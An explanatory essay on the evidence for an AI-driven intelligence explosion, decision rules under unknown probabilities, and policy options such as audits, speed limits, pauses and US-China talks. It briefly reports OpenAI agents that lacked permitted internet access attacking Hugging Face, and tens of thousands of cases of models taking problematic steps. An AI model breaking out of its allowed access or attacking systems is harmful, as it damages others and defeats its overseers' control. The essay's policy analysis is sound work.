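Here *a* is how strongly an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research. χ (chi) is the share of that gain that reaches the next AI system after testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which research gets harder as AI improves. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next when *R* is above one and fades when *R* is below one. This threshold is closely related to the one that Cunningham and colleagues use for the strength of the feedback loop.

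A company could cross the threshold without building a more intelligent model. Suppose *a* is twice as large as σ. If 40% of the potential gain reaches the next system, *R* is 0.8. If the company gets better at checking and adopting ideas from its AI agents, so that 60% reaches the next system, *R* rises to 1.2.

Epidemiologists use a number similar to *R*, and an epidemic shows how it differs from speed. Suppose each case of a disease leads to 0.8 others, and travellers bring in 1,000 new cases in each round of infection. Cases will level off at 5,000 a round, even though the disease would die out without the travellers. If each case instead leads to 1.2 others, but the outbreak starts with one person, there will be only about six cases a round after ten rounds, and it will take 47 rounds to reach 5,000. Extra staff and chips in AI research act much like the travellers. They can make progress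 very fast while *R* is below one, and progress can be slow at first even when *R* is above one.

The delay between an improvement and its effect on later research also limits the speed. If *R* is above one and the delay is τ, the effect of a small improvement can't double faster than this, however many researchers and chips the company adds:

*shortest doubling time* = τ × ln 2 / ln *R*

With a six-month delay, the shortest doubling time is 3.6 years if *R* is 1.1 and six months if *R* is 2. A company that had only just crossed the threshold would therefore see little effect at first.

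Burtsev simulates several strengths of feedback. He sets the pace so that, without feedback, human-level AI arrives after 24 years, roughly in line with expert surveys. He also assumes a six-month delay. The row with five times the research pace follows from his equation, but he didn't simulate it.

| Scenario | Highest *R* | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
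| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| No feedback, five times the research pace | 0 | 4.8 | 14.4 |
| Weak feedback | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Moderate feedback | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strong feedback | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong feedback | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Human-level AI arrives at almost the same time in two of Burtsev's scenarios, one with five times the research pace and one with very strong feedback. Superintelligence then takes another 14 years in the first but less than six months in the second. Someone who knew only when human-level AI had arrived couldn't tell which to expect. The years aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose the strength of feedback and the positions of both milestones for illustration, and he says no direct measurements exist for the most important quantities. He also expects *R* to fall below one again as a given approach to AI runs out of improvements, though a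 new approach could raise it.

Studying companies one at a time could also miss that the industry as a whole has crossed the threshold for self-sustaining progress. Suppose two companies each have an *R* of 0.7 on their own, and each company's improvements add another 0.4 by speeding up the other's research. Together they have an *R* of 1.1. In Burtsev's simulations, a group of companies that shared improvements freely went from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for closed laboratories, even though the group put less effort into research. So even if METR's findings at Anthropic showed that the company's own feedback was too weak to sustain progress, they couldn't rule out self-sustaining progress across the industry.

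Ord adds that no finite stretch of data can show whether growth is heading towards infinity, because faster growth later can make up for slow growth earlier. In his example, a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the growth rate then keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure will be about 310 times its starting level by the end of the twelfth month. If growth instead stays at 30%, the measure will be about 18 times its starting level, and if growth falls back to 10%, about four times.

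Ord still counts the strength of feedback as evidence, but measurements of intelligence are noisy, and small differences near the threshold lead to very different outcomes. However, an explosion only has to be fast and need not continue forever, so people inside a company could recognise one once it had started. It is harder to recognise one early enough to act on it.

### Why the same evidence supports both sides

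CSET tried to find evidence that would settle the disagreement. In July 2025 it brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. CSET describes four:

- Explosion: AI takes over more and more of the research, and the speed-up grows from tenfold to a hundredfold and beyond, because faster progress soon removes each obstacle.
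- Fizzle: AI takes over more and more of the research, but the results aren't enough to drive further improvement, and progress levels off early.
- Amdahl's law: some tasks resist automation and limit the overall pace, so people stay closely involved.
- Expanding pie: whenever AI takes over a task, researchers find that further progress needs some new kind of human contribution. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central.

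People who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can both explain away evidence against their view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics saw a lack of general intelligence, while others blamed poor software tools and expected rapid improvement once the tools got better. When AI automates a larger share of research tasks, believers in fast progress expect this to speed up automation of the rest. Sceptics reply that these tasks were the easiest to describe and check, so AI is only reaching the next obstacle sooner.

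METR's finding of a doubled pace fits all four pictures. It could be an early stage of an explosion or of a fizzle, the most that Amdahl's law allows if people still do half the work, or the result of researchers moving on to new tasks. To make the evidence more useful, people on each side could say in advance what would change their minds. Someone who thinks human tasks limit the speed-up to about twofold would be wrong if progress at a company became four times as fast without extra people or chips. Someone who expects an explosion within two years of AI leading most research tasks would be wrong if the pace stayed the same over that time.

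Despite their disagreements, the participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that preparations should begin now. They also thought more data would help, even if it couldn't settle everything. The proposals from CSET, Burtsev and Ord point to a few especially informative measurements:

- the pace of progress with unreleased models included, compared with growth in staff and computing power
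- how much each new model raises research productivity compared with the previous one, which METR researchers call the most uncertain link in the feedback loop
- the generation time, with separate figures for a model's initial training and its later training by trial and error
- success on messy tasks, and the ability to pick up new facts and skills while working
- the size of the tasks that researchers give to AI, and how often people have to step in
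- how long companies use their models internally before releasing them

Burtsev thinks the most telling sign is whether each gain in research ability is getting better at producing the next. A single benchmark trend can't show this. The time between model generations can also be misleading. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training only a month or two apart, but their training runs may have overlapped, so the dates don't show that each model helped build the next.

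Knowing whether researchers keep finding new work to do would help to distinguish the expanding pie from Amdahl's law. If they spend their time on the same few tasks each year, those tasks are probably the bottleneck, and automating them could speed up research a lot. If their work keeps changing, automating today's tasks may only reveal new ones.

CSET expects tests of AI ability to give earlier warning than company data, because a model can do a task before its developer relies on it. It describes a ladder of research skills that rises from engineering to running experiments, having ideas, and setting a research strategy. When the report came out in January 2026, CSET knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. METR's test of whether models can design useful evaluations begins to fill that gap, and models have so far failed it. CSET warns that clear evidence from the top of the ladder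 may appear only shortly before full automation. It suggests watching how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs, which might indicate when it will reach the top.

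## How to decide when the probability is unknown

Nobody can give a well-founded probability that an intelligence explosion will happen, but governments and companies still have to decide what to do. Harvard Law School's *Radical Optionality*, the announcement of a talk on AI policy, describes two common answers: "we don't know enough; do nothing" and "we know enough; regulate today". The first answer mistakenly treats an unknown probability as zero. People who don't know how likely their house is to catch fire should still buy a smoke alarm, because alarms are cheap and fires are destructive, but their uncertainty doesn't justify moving out.

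### An example with invented costs

Suppose a government can ignore the possibility of an explosion, prepare for it, or halt the development of frontier AI. The table shows the loss from each choice in arbitrary units. All the numbers are invented.

| | If an explosion comes | If none comes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare | 40 | 2 |
| Halt | 10 | 40 |

Halting is meant to prevent an explosion, so the middle column covers every case in which an explosion would happen if nobody intervened. Preparing adds a loss of 2 units whether or not an explosion would happen, and it prevents 62 of the 100 units of damage.

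The usual way to choose is by expected value, which means multiplying each cost by its probability and adding up the results. If *p* is the probability of an explosion, the expected costs are:

- ignore: 100*p*
- prepare: 2 + 38*p*
- halt: 40 − 30*p*

If the probability of an explosion is 10%, ignoring it costs 10 units on average, preparing costs 5.8 and halting costs 37. Preparing costs less than ignoring when the probability is above about 3%, and halting costs less than preparing when it is above about 56%. The government therefore doesn't need an exact probability. Given these costs, someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should both prepare.

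Minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, doesn't need a probability. An option's regret is how much worse its outcome is than the best option's outcome in the same circumstances. If an explosion comes, halting is best, so ignoring has a regret of 90 and preparing a regret of 30. If none comes, ignoring is best, so preparing has a regret of 2 and halting a regret of 40. The rule is to choose the option whose worst regret is smallest, which is preparing, at 30, compared with 40 for halting and 90 for ignoring.

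### If preparation works badly or costs more

The probability at which preparing starts to beat ignoring has a simple formula:

*threshold* = *price of preparing* / *damage it prevents*

The next table changes the price and the damage prevented, and leaves the costs of ignoring and halting as they were.

| Price of preparing | Damage it prevents | Preparing beats ignoring above | Halting beats preparing above | Worst regret of preparing |
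|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62 | 3% | 56% | 30 |
| 10 | 62 | 16% | 44% | 38 |
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 35% | 72 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 27% | 80 |

In the bottom row, ignoring is the best choice up to a probability of about 31% and halting is best above that, so preparing is never best. The case for preparing therefore depends on having cheap measures that would work, and nobody can establish that we have them by thinking about probabilities.

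The two lower rows also show the problem with minimax regret. Halting now has the smallest worst regret, so a government following the rule would halt AI development even if the chance of an explosion were one in a million. The rule is useful for showing how badly each choice could turn out, but it is a poor guide when people know something about the probability.

### When people can't agree on a model

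Decision theorists call uncertainty deep when decision-makers can't agree on probabilities or on the right model. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found similar disagreement in the wider debate about AI, using language models to extract guests' arguments from a popular technology podcast. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about the threat to human survival. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, mostly because of different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about current technology and both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, but the dispute over an intelligence explosion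 looks similar.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed robust decision-making for cases where the probabilities are unknown. It starts from possible plans instead of a forecast. Analysts simulate each plan under many combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails badly, and revise it to cope with them. They prefer a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of conditions to one that does best only if a particular forecast is right. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a study that applied the method to state support for nuclear programmes in Britain.

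The invented example can illustrate a very simple version. Suppose a choice is acceptable if its expected cost is within 10 units of the lowest. Ignoring is then acceptable for probabilities up to 19%, preparing for those up to 71%, and halting for those of 41% or more. A proper analysis would vary the costs as well, and the limit of 10 units is a judgement. But people who can't agree on a probability may find it much easier to agree that it is no higher than 71%.

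### The evidence dilemma

Waiting for better evidence is a natural response to this uncertainty, and sometimes a good one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the risk of waiting in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where they think AI progress before 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

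Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI systems improve from month to month while evidence about their risks takes much longer to gather. If governments act early, they may adopt measures that don't work or that do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm before they act. Bengio and colleagues also cite company secrecy, unreliable tests and slow lawmaking as obstacles, since major laws typically take years to write and apply.

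An intelligence explosion would make the dilemma worse. Suppose that at the current pace, convincing evidence of some danger would appear two years before the danger itself. If progress became ten times as fast, the evidence would appear only about ten weeks before. Forethought uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example. At ten times the speed, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

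Some preparations also take years. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that governments need that long to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design suitable legal powers. They argue that a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late.

The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), mentions two kinds of measure that make the choice less stark. One kind takes effect only when new evidence of a risk appears, so it imposes little burden until then. The other requires developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. This is more demanding, because a developer who lacks that evidence can't release even a harmless model.

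### What it is worth to learn more

The value of information is how much it improves a decision on average. In the example with a 10% chance of an explosion, the best choice is to prepare, at an expected cost of 5.8. If the government could find out for certain whether an explosion was coming, it would halt if so, at a cost of 10, and otherwise do nothing, at no cost. Its average cost would be 1, so perfect information would be worth 4.8 units, more than twice the cost of the preparations themselves.

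Real warning signs are worth less than a perfect test. A test that detected half of all coming intelligence explosions and never gave a false alarm would reduce the expected loss from 5.8 to 4.3, a gain of 1.5 units. A result that came too late to act on would be worth nothing, and the clearest evidence about AI research may well arrive late.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the chance to learn is also a reason to delay irreversible steps. They were writing about land use, which a dam can illustrate. Suppose a dam would bring benefits of 20 units but permanently destroy a valley. If left alone, the valley is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 30. Its expected value is 15, so building the dam looks better. Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal the valley's value but reduce the dam's benefits by 2 units.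 People would then build the dam if the valley is worth nothing, gaining 18, and keep the valley if it is worth 30. Waiting therefore brings 24 units on average, compared with 20 from building at once.

If they learned nothing during the year, waiting would bring only 18, so the chance to learn adds 6 units to the value of waiting. Economists call this addition quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

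AI developers face some choices that are hard or impossible to reverse. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall them later. Letting AI systems design their successors without supervision might also be hard to reverse. In both cases, delay could be worthwhile even if going ahead looks slightly better on current evidence. But the OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. Winter and Bullock say that regulations are harder to change than people expect, so the same reasoning counts against passing a detailed law too soon.

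The result also depends on Arrow and Fisher's assumption that people would learn about the consequences of development whether or not they went ahead, as Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*. This assumption only partly holds for AI. People can study a valley without flooding it, but they learn much of what they know about AI by building and using it. A complete halt could therefore stop some of the research that would show whether the halt was necessary. Option value is a better argument for smaller, reversible steps that still produce evidence than for a complete halt.

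### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Expected value can justify almost anything if the stakes are large enough. If preparation prevented 62 million units of damage instead of 62, spending 2 units on it would be worthwhile at a probability of about one in 31 million. If the damage were infinite, spending any amount would be worthwhile at any probability above zero. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. They say this kind of reasoning strongly influences people who work on AI safety.

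The objection is right about infinite stakes. Anyone could demand any sacrifice by describing a terrible enough disaster, and both sides could do this. Winter and Bullock aren't convinced that the risks of AI are "more infinite" than its benefits, since powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If there are infinities on both sides, we can't use expected value to decide.

Some philosophers would treat probabilities below a certain level as zero. This blocks the wager, but the level is arbitrary and small risks add up. If a thousand independent disasters each have a one in 10,000 chance of happening, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one will happen, and a government that ignored each one would be unprepared.

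The argument for preparing for an intelligence explosion doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. In the example, the stakes are finite and the threshold is 3%. If only half of explosions did the damage in the table and the rest were harmless, preparation would prevent 31 units on average, and the threshold would rise to about 6%. To reject the argument, a sceptic has to claim that the probability is below the threshold, or that the available preparations are expensive or useless. The first claim is hard to defend on the present evidence, because most central estimates of the returns to AI research are above one, and the best arguments against an explosion are strongest against its most extreme forms.

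Winter and Bullock come close to the mistake when they argue that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on being ready, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost a thousand times over. This may be true of the first measures a government takes, but each further measure has to be justified by the additional damage it would prevent. Spending another 18 units to prevent only another 10 units of damage isn't worthwhile at any probability. Governments also have limited political capital and other disasters to prepare for.

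### Whether policy should use probabilities at all

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is more fundamental. They think nobody has a sound basis for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, so governments shouldn't base policy on such figures. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to support a probability:

- Past cases. Insurers use records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to extinction caused by AI.
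- A reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts depends on size, and they have observed thousands of small ones. No comparable theory exists for AI.
- Personal judgement. Forecasters can give a number without explaining it, but the numbers then vary enormously.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more, and a quarter at 0.25% or less. The median among people with a strong forecasting record was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

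A good record in forecasting other events doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate very small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet with a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of the two was better.

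This is a strong argument against relying on a precise probability of extinction, but it applies less well to an intelligence explosion. People can partly measure the pace of research, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful if the milestones are clearly defined. There is also some theory, although its inputs are uncertain. The damage an explosion would do is harder to estimate than its probability. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that even the direction of a policy's effects may be in doubt, and a better value for *p* would not remove that doubt.

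A government that refuses to use probabilities still has to decide whether to prepare. If it agrees with the costs in the table and does nothing, it is acting as though the chance of an explosion were below 3%. Judging whether the probability is above or below a threshold is easier than estimating the probability itself, but it won't always be enough to decide. A range as wide as the one in the tournament, from 0.25% to 12%, includes values on both sides of the 3% threshold.

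Narayanan and Kapoor still make a strong case that it is illegitimate for a democratic state to restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government can spend a modest sum on a disputed risk, as it does on many others. It needs a much better justification to forbid companies and researchers from doing something, and one forecaster's guess that the probability is 20% wouldn't be enough.

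### How early action can do harm

Early rules can fail even when the danger is real. Kapoor and Narayanan (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) recall that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made largely obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They also blame excessive regulation of nuclear power for many deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy might have prevented.

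Regulation can also settle on the wrong categories. A law might class all uses of AI in insurance as high-risk, although reading a scanned form is far less risky than rejecting a claim. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same models, so attackers could exploit one flaw in all of them. Such rules would probably burden the leading companies least.

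To include this kind of harm in the worked example, suppose there is a one in four chance that preparations go wrong and do an extra 20 units of harm, whether or not an explosion comes. That adds 5 units to the average loss from preparing and raises the threshold from 3% to 11%. With an even chance of 40 units of harm instead, the average loss would be 22 units and preparing would never be the best choice. The danger of bad rules is therefore a serious objection to heavy restrictions presented as preparation, but a weak objection to hiring experts or collecting information, which do little damage if they turn out to be unnecessary.

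Uncertainty about the future is also a reason to doubt confident claims on either side. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented under their essay that if forecasts are so unreliable, they can't be confident of that either. The reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but added that they should also help if it is high. This is a fair correction, because a plan that works only if the risk is low isn't robust.

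People who expect an explosion can make the opposite mistake and treat an unknown probability as 50%. This figure comes from how they divide up the possibilities, not from any information about AI. Giving equal chances to an explosion and no explosion makes the probability one half. Dividing the future into slower, steady and accelerating progress, as Bengio and colleagues do, would make it a third. Their report also includes four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, which would make it a quarter.

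### Matching the action to the probability

Measures that would be worthwhile even without an intelligence explosion are justified however unlikely one is. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls these "no regret" policies and includes greater technical expertise in government among them, but not every measure that strengthens society. Encouraging companies to release open models, for example, would spread the means of defence more widely but could also make a superintelligent system harder to control.

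Cheap, effective measures that are useful only in an intelligence explosion are worth taking if the probability of one is at least a few per cent. For measures that cost several times as much or prevent much less damage, the threshold is somewhere between 10% and 20%. The argument supports many of these measures too, but they should be easy to reverse, because the estimates of their costs and benefits could be badly wrong.

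Lasting restrictions on what companies may build or release need a higher probability and better evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay on extraordinary intervention is a useful guide to how much higher. They would require stronger justification the more a measure rests on harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

A general halt requires a higher probability of an explosion than any other option, more than one half in the original example, and it also has to work. Winter and Bullock expect authoritarian states to continue AI research if democracies restrict it. If this raised the loss from halting when an explosion occurs from 10 units to 40, preparing would be at least as good as halting at every probability.

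A government could instead prepare now and plan to halt only if a warning sign appears. How well this works depends on how reliable the sign is. Suppose it appears before half of all explosions and gives a false alarm in 10% of cases where none is coming. Planning to halt on the warning then beats preparation alone only if the probability of an explosion is above about 20%. At lower probabilities, too many alarms are false, and each false alarm loses 40 units. Halving the rate of false alarms would lower that threshold to about 11%.

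## What governments and companies could prepare now

The clearest warning signs would appear inside AI companies, and governments have few ways to slow the research if those signs worry them. Chan and colleagues, CSET and Forethought have suggested measures that would help. Chan's co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, but Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity, so their employers haven't agreed to the proposals.

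### Making research automation visible

Outsiders depend mostly on what companies choose to publish about their use of AI in research, which CSET calls patchy. Collecting this information takes effort, some of it is commercially sensitive, and companies may prefer figures that attract investors. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to send standard reports to them and to outside auditors. The reports would cover how companies divide their research spending, how much of the research AI does, how long training runs take, how companies supervise the AI systems that do research, and what has gone wrong.

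Reports on training times would be especially useful because they help show how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. If a company's training runs shrank from twelve weeks to four, the cycle could repeat up to three times as often, and outsiders would know this before the resulting models appeared.

If no explosion comes, the direct cost of reporting is small, since companies already collect many of these figures. However, CSET reports that some workshop participants with government experience said companies are quite willing to share information informally, and that strict legal duties could give company lawyers more say over what staff tell officials. A law could also lock in indicators that soon become outdated. A short list that a regulator can revise would avoid some of these problems. The list would also have to define which incidents matter, since no regulator could review them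 all. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

Auditors who work inside a company could check its figures. Chan and colleagues compare them to inspectors from the US nuclear regulator, who are stationed at power plants, and from the federal bank supervisor. METR's investigation at Anthropic used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Permanent teams of that size at six companies would need only 15 people, and they could find ordinary security failures even if an intelligence explosion never happened. The greater drawback is the risk of leaking secrets. Auditors would also need to report to someone other than the public, because redactions would otherwise hide their best evidence, as they did in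 METR's case.

Protecting whistleblowers would take even fewer resources. Most existing laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, but an alarming acceleration of AI research might be legal. CSET points to California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, as an example of protection designed for this situation.

Existing rules do little to reveal how much of their research AI companies have automated. Chan and colleagues looked at several, including SB 53, the European Union's code of practice and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. They found that the rules either don't adequately cover AI used for research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. CSET adds that the EU's AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

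Voluntary commitments have moved faster. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

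Later that month, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies met officials on 3 December to set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

| Deadline | What the companies have agreed or aim to do |
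|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how they will introduce internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That is worth doing after the attack on Hugging Face, but the milestones don't require companies to disclose how much of their research is done by AI or how fast their unreleased models are improving. A company could meet every deadline without telling outsiders that an intelligence explosion had started.

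### Making it possible to slow down

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare conditions that companies must meet before they scale up automated research. A company might have to show that it can monitor the AI systems doing its research, or consult more widely before going further. Governments could also limit how much AI capabilities grow in a given period, which Chan and colleagues call a "speed limit" in their summary.

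A speed limit might, for example, allow a gain of 30 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about twice the recent pace. As long as progress stayed near the trend, the limit would require nothing of companies except testing. If progress became ten times as fast, a company would use up its yearly allowance in about ten weeks and have to wait more than nine months before advancing further. But the index measures research skill poorly, and a company could withhold its best model from testing. The limit would therefore depend on auditors who can examine unreleased models. It would also have to be set carefully, because Anthropic might already be gaining close to 30 points a year if METR is right that the company's pace has doubled.

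Another proposal is to run some tests and research systems on networks with no outside connection. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July weren't supposed to have internet access. Isolation is inconvenient because agents can't download software or look things up. But Chan and colleagues would require it only for certain systems, and preventing a few attacks like July's could justify the inconvenience even if no intelligence explosion comes.

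They also suggest that governments, AI companies and data centre operators work out in advance how to pause particular research jobs. Preparing a procedure that is never used would take little more than time for planning and drills. Using it wrongly would do more harm, because useful research would stop and a government could use it against companies it dislikes.

Forethought suggests slowing an intelligence explosion by starting it earlier. If researchers find many of the possible software improvements now, fewer will remain for AI to find quickly later, and progress will be slower at its peak. But nobody knows how many improvements exist, so the plan risks bringing the explosion forward without noticeably slowing it. Even if no explosion were coming, the plan would leave less time to prepare for the ordinary risks of better AI.

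So far, companies have relied on their own promises. According to CSET, several have safety frameworks that call for stronger safeguards once a model becomes good enough at AI research, but these frameworks are at an early stage. Companies can also rewrite their own rules. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change makes commercial sense, but it removes the commitment in a close race, when companies are most tempted to take risks.

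Companies have nevertheless paused after things went wrong. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses show that stopping is technically possible and that companies can tolerate short stops. If capabilities double every four months, a two-week pause delays progress by little more than a tenth of a doubling. But all the pauses followed security problems that the companies could see, so they don't show whether a company would stop because its research was going too fast when everything still seemed to be working.

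### The case against slowing down

Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence but also says "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In October he set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Members of the task force now also discuss with the companies how to carry out the industry accord, and their job of keeping America ahead gives them a reason to avoid any safeguard that might endanger its lead.

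Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. If companies hold back dangerous models themselves, a general slowdown would also delay the safe ones. This argument is good when the danger is a flaw in a particular model, but much weaker when the danger is the speed of the whole field, because a company that slows down alone hardly changes that speed and falls behind its competitors.

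Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, seems more worried. VOA reports that he published an essay in November arguing that AI researchers need to leave the "default path" to avoid handing society over to AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

The most serious objection to pausing is the fear of losing to a rival, and an intelligence explosion would strengthen it. Suppose one country is four months ahead of another and pauses for three months while its rival continues. Its lead shrinks to one month. If research is running at ten times today's pace, the three months it gave up are equivalent to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A country that expects an explosion therefore has more reason to fear pausing alone, even though it also has more reason to want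 a pause.

If both countries pause, the lead stays the same, but each has to know that the other has stopped. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways to verify agreements before they need them. Developing these tools costs some research money, but they could still help enforce other AI agreements if no intelligence explosion comes. War games and regularly sharing information about incidents are also cheap, and could keep one government from mistaking another's accident for an attack.

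Forethought proposes that the leading power could instead build a large lead and then use some of it to slow down. CSET notes that chip export controls could help the United States and its allies do this, since rivals' access to chips would limit how fast they could automate research. But a rival may act before the lead becomes decisive. Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of a decisive military advantage could lead states to threaten or take preemptive action.

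The United States and China had held their first AI dialogue by late September, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. They then agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 19 November, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He added that the US would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*.

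VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. The agreement also doesn't cover the pace of AI research, so inspectors would have nothing to check. Regular contact may still make a real agreement easier to reach later, but as of December this one gives neither country a reason to believe the other would slow down.

### What can't wait for better AI

Some people who expect superintelligence think that most other preparation is pointless. If it has the wrong goals, it will take over and the other problems won't matter. If it has the right goals, it can solve them. Forethought agrees that some work can wait. Searching by hand for new drugs, for example, will look like wasted effort if AI can soon do it much faster. But it argues that people should start now in any of these cases:

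- The problem will arrive before AI that can solve it. A small group might seize power using AI of only moderate ability, and more capable AI would then be under its control.
- The chance to solve the problem will disappear first. Treaties take years to negotiate, and leaders who take office before an explosion may still be there when it begins.
- Work done now would make AI's help arrive sooner, improve it or let more people use it. Officials may be unable to use good AI advice in a crisis if their security rules still forbid it.

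The second case includes agreements that are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence first and China has a 20% chance, and the winner would control everything. Each country values controlling everything at 100 units, 80% at 95 and 20% at 60. These numbers are invented, but they reflect the reasonable idea that each additional share matters less than the one before. Without a deal, the race is worth 80 units on average to the United States and 20 to China. A deal that guarantees them 80% and 20% of the total is worth 95 and 60, so both should want it.

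If the United States then won, it would gain only 5 units by breaking the deal, but China might be unable to stop it. Forethought admits that making such promises credible is very hard. It helps a little that the gain is so small, and inspections or power-sharing arrangements that began before the race ended would help too. A country that was almost certain of winning would have much less reason to sign.

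The test identifies urgent problems, but not whether people can do anything about them. Forethought applies it to the ownership of resources in space, because countries may agree by about 2027 on new rules that last for decades. A few experts could work on this at little cost. But the benefits depend on a long chain of events after an intelligence explosion, so this work shouldn't take attention away from defences that might be needed much sooner.

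### Defences, emergency plans and checks on power

AI won't speed up attacks and defences equally. In computer security, Chan and colleagues expect that both could move at the speed of AI. In biology, a virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to each patient. Suppose designing a vaccine takes eight weeks and producing and distributing it takes forty. If AI cuts the design time to one week, the whole process still takes 41 weeks, down from 48.

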